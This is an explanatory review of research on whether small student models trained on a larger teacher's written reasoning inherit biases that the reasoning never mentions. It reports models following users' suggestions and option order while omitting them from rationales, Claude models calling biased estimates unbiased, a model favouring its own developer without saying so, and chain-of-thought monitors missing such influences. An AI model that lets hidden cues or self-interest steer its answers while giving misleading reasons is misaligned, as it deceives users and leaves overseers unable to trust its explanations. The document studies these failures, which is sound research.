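# Whether student models inherit a teacher's unstated biases from its written reasoning

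## How students learn from written reasoning, and what an unstated bias is

Language models often solve hard problems more accurately when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call that text a rationale, a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. The models that do this best are large and costly to run. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that serving one model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes at least 350 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore have a large model, the teacher, write training text for a small one, the student. In rationale distillation, they fine-tune the student (train it further) on questions paired with the teacher's rationales and answers.

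A teacher's rationale does not always include everything that influenced its answer. A user's remark that the answer is probably B, or the order of the options, can change the teacher's answer without either appearing in its rationale. The student then trains on text that omits the influence. Few experiments have directly tested whether the student inherits the bias anyway, and the result likely depends on details of the training procedure.

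### The procedure

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, set out the method in three steps. They gave each question to a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with an instruction to think step by step, and collected the rationale and the final answer. They then compared that answer with the known right one and threw away every sample that disagreed, a step known as a correctness filter. Finally they fine-tuned students of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on what remained, using next-token prediction, the same objective that language models train on from the start. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

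Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, in one line:

L = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question, the t's are the tokens of the rationale followed by those of the answer, and P is the probability that the student gives to each token in turn. The loss falls as the student gives the training text higher probability. Because the rationale and answer are trained on as one string, predicting the answer lowers the loss just as much when the steps don't support it as when they do.

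The correctness filter checks only the end of that string. Ho and colleagues examined the samples that passed it on one dataset of questions about dates and found reasoning errors in 27.6% of them. They warn that the problem is worst for multiple-choice questions, where a teacher can pick the right letter by chance.

Two other kinds of distillation differ from this one in what the student receives. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the losses for each. In the older kind, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

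L = −Σⱼ Σₖ q(k) log p(k)

where j runs over positions in the text, k over the vocabulary, and q and p are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at that position. Suppose a teacher gives the letter A a probability of 0.50 and B a probability of 0.45. A student that trains on probabilities receives both numbers. A student that trains on written text receives only the letter that came out, so a lean towards B that fell short of changing the answer mostly disappears from the data.

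In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others. This method is used because a student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and small errors compound over thousands of tokens. If the prompt contains a user's suggestion, the teacher's scores can reflect it at every token, regardless of what is written in the rationale.

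### From STaR to current practice

The sample, filter and fine-tune loop dates from 2022, when *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues) introduced a version in which one model was both teacher and student. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, wrote rationales for a set of questions, then saw the right answers to the ones it had failed and tried those again. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the rationales that led to correct answers and repeated the cycle. The resulting model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained on answers alone and 73.0% for a GPT-3 model about thirty times larger. The method remains a standard point of comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as its main iterative baseline, but notes that *STaR*'s accuracy gains often come with much worse calibration, the match between a model's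 confidence and how often it is right.

Ho and colleagues used a large model as the teacher and much smaller models as students. Training on up to 64 different rationales per question raised their largest student's score from 33% to 53% on a set of arithmetic word problems. Hsieh and colleagues trained their student to produce the answer and the rationale as two separate tasks, so that in use it could answer without writing any reasoning. On one benchmark of logical inference, a 770-million-parameter student beat the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM after training on 80% of the available data. Where human labels were missing, they used the teacher's own answers as labels. Without an answer key, those answers can't be checked and filtered, so any biased answers enter the training set.

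In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the procedure at a far larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes about 800,000 training samples, three quarters of them mathematics and code. About 600,000 are reasoning problems, for which the company generated several responses per prompt and kept only the correct ones. It also dropped rationales that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. The other 200,000 or so cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and human annotators checked those outputs. DeepSeek used the full set to fine-tune existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company reported that these students outperformed small models it had trained directly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards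 for its own attempts.

By late 2026 developers were using both written text and teacher scores to train students. Lambert says developers commonly distil training data from closed commercial models into smaller open ones. He lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among leading models trained with newer forms of teacher-student distillation. Some developers now use several specialist teachers for one student, which makes it harder to tell where a trait came from.

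The early papers on rationale distillation raise inherited bias as a caution in their ethics statements. Ho and colleagues write that a teacher's biased or toxic characteristics could pass to the student, and propose filtering out samples that show them. Hsieh and colleagues discuss the issue in two sentences. Wang and colleagues mention social bias, and add that faithful rationales would at least let users see the basis for a prediction. All three groups mean bias that a reader could find in the text. The ethics statement in *DeepSeek-R1* discusses jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, but not inherited bias.

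In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues note that a model might choose an answer immediately and then write a rationale to justify it, which would let it "generate unbiased rationales while selecting answers in a biased way". A filter that searches rationales for biased content would let all of these rationales through.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a teacher model which of these cities lies furthest north: (A) Rome, (B) New York, (C) Madrid or (D) Athens. The user adds, "I think it's B, but I'm not sure." The right answer is Rome. The teacher writes that New York has long, snowy winters while the other three have milder ones, that colder winters go with higher latitudes, and that New York must therefore lie furthest north. It answers B, and its rationale never mentions the user's remark.

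The remark is a cue, meaning a feature of the prompt that should not affect the answer. An option's position in the list is another cue. Agreeing with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

This one response cannot establish that the cue did anything, since the winters of New York mislead plenty of people who have had no hint. To find out, a researcher has to put the same questions to the model with and without the cue and count. The bias rate is the difference:

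bias rate = share of answers matching the cue, with the cue present − share matching it, with the cue absent

Suppose that over 100 questions, the teacher picks a particular option on each question 55 times when the user suggests it and 15 times when the user suggests nothing. The bias rate is the difference, 40 percentage points. An option always has some position, so the bias rate for position compares how often the model picks an option when it is listed second, say, with how often it picks the same option when it is listed elsewhere.

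An unstated bias is the part of a cue's influence that is not mentioned in the rationale. If 50 of the 55 rationales in the example don't mention the user's remark, most of the 40 points must be unstated. If a rationale included "the user suggests B, and I have no better information", the same bias would be stated, and anyone preparing training data could find it with a text search.

A correctness filter would discard the New York sample, because B is wrong, but it would not remove the bias from the data. If the user suggests the right option in 100 prompts and a wrong one in another 100, a biased teacher might answer 90 of the first group correctly and 30 of the second. The filter keeps these 120 correct samples, and the answer agrees with the user in 90 of them. An unbiased teacher that answers 60 of each group correctly also leaves 120 samples, but the answer agrees with the user in only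 60. Both sets would pass any accuracy check, but in the biased teacher's set the user's suggestion is a good predictor of the answer.

### Three things a student could inherit

The most obvious bias a student might inherit is a *cue response*, in which it moves towards a user's suggestion on new questions, as its teacher did. The student can learn this most directly from training prompts that still contain the suggestions, because the data then links the suggestions to the answers. If the prompts no longer contain them, the student would have to learn the response from subtler features of the teacher's text.

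A *fixed preference* appears even without the cue. Suppose every suggestion in the teacher's prompts named B, and the suggestions were removed before the student saw the prompts. The training set would still contain too many B answers, and the student may learn to answer B more often whether or not a prompt contains a suggestion. The bias rate does not capture this. A student that picks B 45% of the time both with and without a suggestion has a bias rate of zero, although B is right only a quarter of the time if the options are in random order. To detect a fixed preference, researchers have to separately report how often the student picks B without a suggestion, on questions with the options shuffled.

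The last possibility is a *habit of arguing towards a conclusion already chosen*. The student settles on an answer early, for whatever reason, and writes steps that lead to it. The habit doesn't favour any particular answer letter or the user's suggestion. One sign of it would be that the student responds to cues that were absent from training. For example, a student trained on text shaped by users' suggestions might also be easily swayed by the order of the options.

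This habit is the hardest of the three to trace to a teacher, since a student can acquire something like it from an ordinary dataset. In *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest that a student may form a "preset answer" on reading a question, based on surface matches such as "swimsuit" in the question and "swim" in an option. They suggest that this answer then narrows the reasoning the student writes. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on ChatGPT's rationales scored 59.6% on school science questions unlike its training data, while the same model trained on answers alone scored 71.6%. When they trained the rationale and the answer as separate steps, the score rose to between 70.6% and 71.8%. That fits their explanation, but they did not observe a preset answer directly, and other effects of splitting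 the training could account for the recovery.

### The comparison that would show inheritance

Since students can pick up biases from several places, a biased student with a biased teacher proves little. Inheritance requires a comparison between two copies of the same student, trained on the same questions, one with text from a biased source and one with text from an unbiased source:

inheritance = bias rate after training on the biased source − bias rate after training on the unbiased source

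Measuring the student only before and after training is a weaker test than comparing it with a copy trained on unbiased rationales, because fine-tuning itself can raise the bias rate. Suppose the student's bias rate rises from 20 points to 45 after it trains on the biased teacher's rationales, while the copy's rises from 20 to 35. Fine-tuning itself then accounts for 15 of the student's 25 added points, and only 10 are inherited from the teacher.

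The two training sets should also match in size, length and accuracy. Accuracy matters because less accurate teachers tend to produce less accurate students, and a student that is worse at the task may follow suggestions more readily for that reason alone. Ho and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter student with different versions of GPT-3 as teachers and found that better teachers produced better students.

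Choosing the unbiased source takes care. Another model or a human writer will differ from the teacher in style and knowledge. Asking the same teacher the same questions without the cue avoids this problem, but the experimenter must then decide what prompt the student sees. If the prompt includes the user's suggestion but the teacher wrote the rationale without seeing it, the student may learn to ignore suggestions. Its bias rate might fall from 20 points to 5, while a copy trained on the biased source stays at 20. The formula would then give 15 points of inheritance, even though training on the biased source did not make the student more biased. Reporting the bias rate before training as well would show whether one copy's rate rose or the other's fell.

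Researchers have run matched comparisons of this kind for traits other than cue-driven bias. Wang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter students on rationales from a single 20-billion-parameter teacher, and varied how the teacher selected its words so that some sets of rationales supported their answers better than others. Students trained on the more supportive rationales generally wrote rationales that were a better guide to their own answers. This is evidence that students can inherit a loose fit between reasoning and answer, which is relevant to the habit of arguing towards a chosen conclusion. It doesn't show whether students would also inherit a response to a particular cue.

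## Tests of teachers: which cues sway them and which they mention

A student can inherit an unstated bias only from a teacher that has one. Researchers usually test for such biases by asking a model each question with and without a cue. If the model switches to the answer the cue points to, they check whether its rationale mentions the cue. The *switch rate* is the share of questions on which the model switches to the cued answer, and the *mention rate* is the share of those switches in which the rationale mentions the cue.

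The switch rate is related to the bias rate:

bias rate = (switches to the cued answer − switches away from it) ÷ number of questions

The teacher in the earlier example, with a bias rate of 40 points over 100 questions, might have switched to the cued answer 44 times and away from it 4 times. Most studies report only the switches to the cued answer. A few switches happen by chance. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models changed 1% to 5% of their answers because of randomness or small differences in wording, compared with roughly 10% to 30% when the prompt contained a cue.

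### From GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Some of their prompts contained a suggested answer. Others began with worked examples whose right answer was always the same letter, a pattern that a model could apply to a new question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their rationales. When a cue pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The teachers in the early distillation papers were models of that generation or older.

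Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long rationales before answering, still don't mention many cues in those rationales. Chen and colleagues tested two such models with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

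Chua and Evans compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. One of their cues was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. A second model judged whether each rationale indicated that this opinion had affected the answer, and merely repeating the opinion did not count. DeepSeek-R1 met this standard in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 7%.

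The rate for DeepSeek-R1 varied widely with the cue. It was 34% for a long argument in favour of one option, and 25% for a black square that marked the right option in the worked examples and a possibly wrong one in the new question. It was 6% for an answer inserted into the model's own earlier turn, followed by a request to reconsider. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

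Chua and Evans suggest that older models learned to leave cues out because developers trained them with reward models, which score a whole response according to human preferences. A reward model can't detect that a cue changed the answer, so it may penalize a line about respecting the professor's choice. DeepSeek-R1's rewards depended mainly on whether the final answer was right. The researchers had no access to the reward models developers used, so they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses instead, and it scored the ones that left the cue out higher.

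### Rates by type of cue

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the paired-prompt test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and use as teachers. He combined each of 498 multiple-choice questions with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The switch rate, averaged over the cues, ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 41.2%.

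The five text cues produced 10,276 switches. Two classifiers checked the rationales. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed any rationale without a match to a panel of three language models. The second was Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to decide whether the answer depended on the cue.

| Cue | Switches in about 6,000 runs | Mention rate, search and panel | Mention rate, Claude Sonnet 4 |
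|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's suggested answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A claim that the model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer from a leaked key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

How much unstated bias a cue would leave in training data depends on both how often the model follows the cue and how often it mentions it. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the models acknowledged the professor's suggestion at a higher rate than the claim about an earlier answer. But the professor's suggestion swayed them about three times as often, so it led to more unacknowledged switches, 937 compared with 419.

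The sixth cue, which moved the wrong answer to position A, produced only 186 switches. A pattern across worked examples has a stronger effect. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models hard five-option questions, preceded by examples whose right answers always fell in one position. The examples' rationales were fixed and never named a letter, so only the position differed from the control prompts. Between 10% and 34% of answers changed, depending on the model and the format. A monitor based on GPT-5 was told which position to look for, but it found signs of the pattern in an average of only 5% of the changed answers for six of the models, compared with 75% for Grok 3 Mini. Recent models therefore still follow position and rarely mention it, as GPT-3.5 did.

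Every switch in the table led to a wrong answer, so a correctness filter would remove all of them from a training set. The cued samples that pass this filter are those where the cue pointed to the right answer, and few tests cover them. Young cites one by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other teachers behave the same way, a correctness filter keeps the samples whose rationales are least likely to mention the cue.

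### How far the figures depend on the judge and the text

On the same rationales, the search and panel gave a mention rate of 82.6% across all five cues, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), examines the disagreement. The two methods disagree most on the professor's suggestion, where their rates differ by 43.4 percentage points. The search and panel found an acknowledgement that Claude Sonnet 4 did not in 883 cases, and the reverse happened in only 2. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.06.

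The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B is first of the 12 by one classifier and seventh by the other. For DeepSeek-R1, the search and panel found an acknowledgement rate of 94.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 found 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39%. Young attributes the difference between 74.8% and 39% to his more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

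A text search found the professor mentioned in 96.8% of the switched rationales, so a developer who knew to look for that cue could remove nearly all of them. The other classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, gave a lower figure because some rationales mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. A reader of such a rationale would not learn that the opinion decided the answer, and a student would train on text in which the opinion and the answer agree.

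The mention rate also depends on which text the developer keeps. Reasoning models write out their thinking and then a shorter answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both parts for keywords in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models gave the cued wrong answer. The keywords appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of cases, in both parts in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0% of the thinking passages contained a keyword, but none of the 819 answers did. Some matches may be accidental, since the keywords included common words such as "source" and "consistent", but the gap is large enough to matter for students trained only on a teacher's answers. Developers who distil from closed models may be unable to get the full thinking. Duzan and Stickland note that the programming interface for the Claude 4.5 models returns only a summary of it.

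### Newer models and biases nobody planted

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Value Leakage* (2026) that recent models often ignore planted hints, so the standard test reveals less about them. They tested instead whether a model's own values influence its answers. In one task, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a donation will go to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version reverses the rule. Most models gave different estimates under the two rules. Qwen and Gemini models often wrote openly about aiming for the good cause, while Claude models repeatedly described their estimates as unbiased.

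In a more realistic task, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose that the company had influenced its answer. GPT models showed no such bias. Betley and colleagues caution that they developed most of the tasks on Claude models, which makes Claude look worse in comparisons.

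Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Inkling. Their cue was a user's preference, such as a political leaning. It appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as an email chain, and the text either summarised the preference or left the model to infer it. They counted a preference as acknowledged only if the rationale recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. They then calculated how often answers followed the preference without such a record:

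unacknowledged share = share following the preference × (1 − share of those that acknowledge it)

For every model, this share was higher when the preference came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. All 15 models also acknowledged inferred preferences less often than summarised ones. A second judge gave higher acknowledgement rates throughout but found the same patterns. These figures don't subtract how often an answer would have taken the user's side anyway, so they are not bias rates. Some of the tailoring is also harmless, such as writing more simply for a novice.

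Experiments with planted cues can only find biases that someone thought to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search. A language model read 30 job, loan or university applications, proposed features that might affect a decision, and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one feature. Seven models then decided on both versions. If a feature has no effect, about as many decisions should flip in one direction as in the other, so the researchers tested whether the two counts differed by more than chance would explain. They dropped any feature that the rationales cited as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

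The surviving biases changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Most favoured women or minority applicants, which earlier researchers had found in hiring. Others were new. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a job whose description mentioned no language, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. A developer searching training data for known cues would probably not look for either of these.

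Reasoning training did not reduce the number of these biases in the one comparison that Arcuschin and colleagues made. They tested QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model trained on written examples. On loan approvals, the filter for cited features removed 97.0% of candidates for QwQ-32B and 97.2% for the other model, and both had the same number of unstated biases. In the professor test, by contrast, Chua and Evans found that a preview version of QwQ-32B mentioned the cue 47% of the time, while no ordinary model exceeded 13%. Reasoning training may lead models to mention conspicuous hints more often without having the same effect on ordinary details.

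The researchers conclude that reasoning training changed which biases appeared. Studies of inheritance therefore need to compare teacher and student on each bias separately, because two related models can have the same number of biases and still be swayed by different cues.

### Is a rationale that omits a cue unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the usual reading of these tests. They argue that a rationale that omits the cue may be incomplete but still describe real parts of the model's computation. That computation is spread across a large network, so a rationale of a few lines has to leave something out.

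To test this, the researchers sampled 128 rationales per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* rationales leading to the cued answer would mention the cue. With the professor cue, the chance rose to nearly 90% at *k* = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. With the metadata and black-square cues, it barely rose for any of the three models. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the model often uses the cue but only sometimes mentions it.

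That is plausible for the professor cue, but the measure makes the rationales seem more transparent than they are. If each rationale has only a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A student trained on all 16 would still see about 14 that leave the cue out.

Barez and colleagues agree that a faithful rationale need not list every internal step, but they require it to disclose the factors that were critical to the answer, which would include a cue that changed it. They also regard any notable degree of unfaithfulness as dangerous. Chen and colleagues found that rationales that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, which suggests that the omissions were not simply due to a lack of space.

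For distillation, the definition of faithfulness matters less than how the cue affected the text. The student doesn't see the cue in the rationale, but if the cue changed the teacher's reasoning, the student trains on the changed reasoning.

### Nudged reasoning and rationalisation

Unstated cues may sway a model through many small nudges. At each sentence, the model could bring up several facts or interpret a fact in several ways, and a cue makes the choices that favour one answer slightly more likely. If a cue raises the chance of a point in favour of answer B from 20% to 25% at each of 40 sentences, the rationale will contain on average about two more points for B than it otherwise would, and each may look ordinary.

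In one of the giraffe rationales that Betley and colleagues print, Claude Opus 4.6 had to stay at or below 40 million spots for the good cause to receive the money. Its first estimate was 54 million. It then reconsidered the number of spots per giraffe several times, lowering the total to 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, where it stopped, though none of its assumptions was absurd on its own. Arcuschin and colleagues give a similar example from a loan decision by Claude Sonnet 4, in which the two applications differed only in a sentence about religion. The model treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern in one rationale and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

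The alternative is rationalisation, in which the cue determines the answer and the rationale has little influence on it. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with the perimeter of a triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13. If the prompt falsely states that the sides add up to 32, a model may work correctly through every step and then copy 32 as the total, so the text differs from an uncued rationale only in its last line.

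Zaman and Srivastava measured the two routes separately by mixing prompts and rationales. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the cued answer after reading a question and a rationale:

direct effect = p(cued question, uncued rationale) − p(uncued question, uncued rationale)

indirect effect = p(uncued question, cued rationale) − p(uncued question, uncued rationale)

Here a "cued rationale" is one the model wrote in response to the cued question, without mentioning the cue. A positive indirect effect means the rationale pushes the model towards the cued answer even when the cue is gone. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was positive for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally the larger of the two for the metadata cue, which reveals an answer, while the indirect effect was generally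 larger for the black squares. The results for larger models were less uniform. With the metadata cue, Qwen3-32B's rationales pushed it away from the cued answer.

The judge that selected these rationales found only 31% of the mentions that human readers found, so some rationales that supposedly omitted the cue probably mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on rationales that contained no words from the cue and reached the same conclusions, but they do not report doing so for this test.

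The two routes would affect a student's training data differently. Nudged text differs from unnudged text throughout, in which facts and doubts it includes, so the student trains on the difference at many tokens. Removing the final answers would leave most of that difference in place, and checking each step for errors might find none. A rationalisation differs mainly in its conclusion, so checking whether the steps support the answer could catch it. Many such samples would train the student on answers that don't follow from the reasoning before them.

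Zaman and Srivastava measured only how a rationale affects the model that wrote it. A student trained on rationales influenced by a cue might learn to favour the same arguments without learning to respond to the cue.

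## What theory predicts a student will inherit

A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would not always share the teacher's biases. The outcome would depend on whether the student's training prompts still contained the cue and, if not, whether the cue had varied between questions. Both conditions follow from the loss that rationale distillation minimises.

### What a perfect imitator learns

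The teacher's behaviour can be written as a probability:

p(r, a | q, c)

This is the chance that the teacher writes rationale r and answer a after reading question q with cue c. It splits into two factors:

p(r, a | q, c) = p(r | q, c) × p(a | q, c, r)

A cue that nudges the reasoning changes the first factor. In a rationalisation, the cue changes the second factor, because the answer depends on the cue even when the rationale stays the same.

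The student's loss is lowest when the probabilities it assigns equal the frequencies in its training data. If 40% of the outputs for a prompt end in B, the student with the lowest loss gives B a probability of 40%. When a developer deletes the cue, prompts that differed for the teacher become identical in the student's training data, and the student learns the average of the teacher's outputs for them.

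*The cue stays in the student's prompt.* There is nothing to average, so the student's distribution s is the teacher's:

s(r, a | q, c) = p(r, a | q, c)

The student would follow suggestions as often as the teacher does and mention them as rarely, and more training data would not help. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proves a similar result for a class of regression methods, which predict numbers rather than text. A student that matches a biased teacher's outputs keeps a constant error at any sample size, because only the teacher's random errors cancel out.

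*The developer removes a cue that varied at random.* The student learns the teacher's behaviour averaged over the cues:

s(r, a | q) = Σ P(c) p(r, a | q, c), summed over c

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that an agent imitating a better-informed teacher learns the average of the teacher's behavior over whatever the agent cannot observe. In one of their examples, an agent faces several doors, say four. The first opens with a code and gives a reward of 1. One of the other three, chosen afresh each time, gives a reward of 2, and the remaining two each give a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which door gives the reward of 2 and always opens it. An imitator that doesn't know this picks among the three at random and loses 0.67 on average, although it could have earned 1 by learning the code.

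If the cue names each of four options equally often, the pushes towards A, B, C and D balance. The student becomes less accurate than an unbiased teacher would have made it, but favours no letter. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) derives the same average for language models and shows that the student is at least as uncertain as its teacher is on average. The student also gets no practice at responding to suggestions. The formula doesn't cover how it reacts when a user makes one, and the student may keep whatever response it had before training.

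The balance depends on the cue being random. Real users are more likely to suggest a popular misconception than an arbitrary option. In that case the average for each question leans towards the misconception, and the student learns to give it unprompted.

*The developer removes a cue that always pointed the same way.* If every suggestion named A, the average has only one term:

s(r, a | q) = p(r, a | q, c = A)

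Without any suggestion, the student now behaves as the teacher did with one, which is the fixed preference described earlier.

Removing suggestions from the student's prompts can therefore make a bias more general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a related effect in fine-tuning experiments. When the training prompt asks for an unwanted trait, the model may learn to show that trait only in response to similar prompts. Leaving suggestions in the student's prompts might likewise confine the bias to prompts that contain suggestions, but users make suggestions all the time.

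### A thousand questions and a correctness filter

In a hypothetical example, a teacher answers 1,000 four-option questions, each with a cue that names one option at random. The teacher follows the cue 40% of the time. Otherwise it ignores the cue and is right 70% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options.

| What the teacher did | Outputs | Answer matches the cue | Correct | Correct and matches the cue |
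|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the cue | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Ignored the cue | 600 | 150 | 420 | 105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 520 | 205 |

The answer matches the cue in 55% of outputs. An unbiased teacher's answers would match a random cue 25% of the time, so the bias rate is 30 percentage points.

Filtering for correct answers leaves 520 samples, including 100 in which the teacher followed the cue. The answer matches the cue in 205 of the 520, or 39%, compared with 25% for an unbiased teacher. The cue therefore helps predict the answer in the filtered samples, as in the earlier example with 200 prompts.

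In the original prompts it was not informative at all, since it named the right option a quarter of the time. The filter created the association by keeping 82% of the samples in which the cue was right (205 of 250) and only 42% of those in which it was wrong (315 of 750). Statisticians know this effect as Berkson's paradox, or selection on a collider: two unrelated things become related once we look only at cases that both helped to select. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, study it in tests that score a model's rationales only on questions it answered correctly. For one model, this restriction raised the measured faithfulness by 7.4 points. Their formula for the gap also fits the training example:

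gap = Cov(X, K) / P(K = 1)

X is 1 when the cue names the right option, and K is 1 when the filter keeps the sample. Their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is 0.205 − 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.075. Dividing by 0.52, the share of samples kept, gives 14 percentage points, which is the difference between how often the cue is right among kept samples (39%) and among all samples (25%).

How much of this a student would pick up depends on what it already knows. Every answer in the filtered set is right, so a student that could solve all the questions would fit the data perfectly without using the cue. The cue lowers the loss only where the student is unsure. By Bayes' rule, a suggestion should multiply the odds it gives the named option by 82/42, or about 1.95:

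| Student's probability for an option | After a suggestion names that option |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 25% | 39% |
| 50% | 66% |

If the student answers in proportion to these probabilities, its bias rate can be at most 14 points, about half the teacher's 30. The effect on hard questions is larger if the student always gives its most probable answer, as models often do in tests. A student with no idea of the answer would then follow every suggestion, because it would assign a probability of 39% to the suggested option and 20% to each of the others. Bias that survives a correctness filter should therefore appear mostly on questions the student finds difficult, and small students should have more of it.

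Suppose the cue always says A, right answers are spread evenly over the letters, and the developer removes the cue before training. With the same figures, the teacher answers A 55% of the time, and after filtering, A is the answer in 205 samples while B, C and D have 105 each. A student trained on these samples would lean towards A when unsure, even if the prompt doesn't suggest an answer.

The developer could easily find this imbalance by counting letters, and could correct it by dropping 100 of the A samples. This wouldn't fix the rationales, because the developer can't tell in which A samples the teacher followed the cue. The teacher would still have followed it in about half of the 105 that remain.

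### The order of the options

A developer can delete a user's remark but not the order of the options, so position always stays in the student's prompt.

Shuffling the options before the teacher sees them spreads the right answers evenly over the letters, but it isn't enough because it doesn't change the teacher's preference. If a teacher picked the first option as readily as the teacher in the example follows its cue, it would still answer A 55% of the time, and in 39% of the samples that pass the filter.

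A second shuffle, after the teacher has answered, works better. The developer gives the student the same options in a new order and changes the letters in the rationale and answer to match. The student doesn't see the order that influenced the teacher, and that order varied at random, so its effects average out across positions and the student has no letter to favour. Traces of the original order may survive in the prose, because changing the letters doesn't even out a rationale that discusses the teacher's first option at length and dismisses the last in a sentence.

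### What the rationales still carry

When the cue varied at random, removing it and filtering for correctness leaves a training set of 520 correct answers, with no letter over-represented. The set still includes the 100 rationales that the teacher wrote by following the cue, and what the student learns from them depends on how the cue affected their text.

Suppose the cue influenced the reasoning, so that these 100 rationales argue for the named option from the start. A student that matches the teacher's average over cues would write as the teacher would after reading a cue drawn at random. It would therefore sometimes choose an option for no reason visible in the prompt and then argue for it.

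If the teacher was rationalising instead, it worked through the question as usual and then gave the option that the cue named. Its reasoning would have pointed to the right answer in 70 of the 100 samples and to a wrong one in the other 30. Reasoning that contradicts the answer after it would then make up about 6% of the filtered set and 30% of the unfiltered set. The student learns from such samples that its own reasoning is an imperfect guide to the answer.

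Averaging also removes only what varies across examples. If a teacher writes more confidently whenever a user suggests an option, that confidence is present whichever option it is, and the student will learn it.

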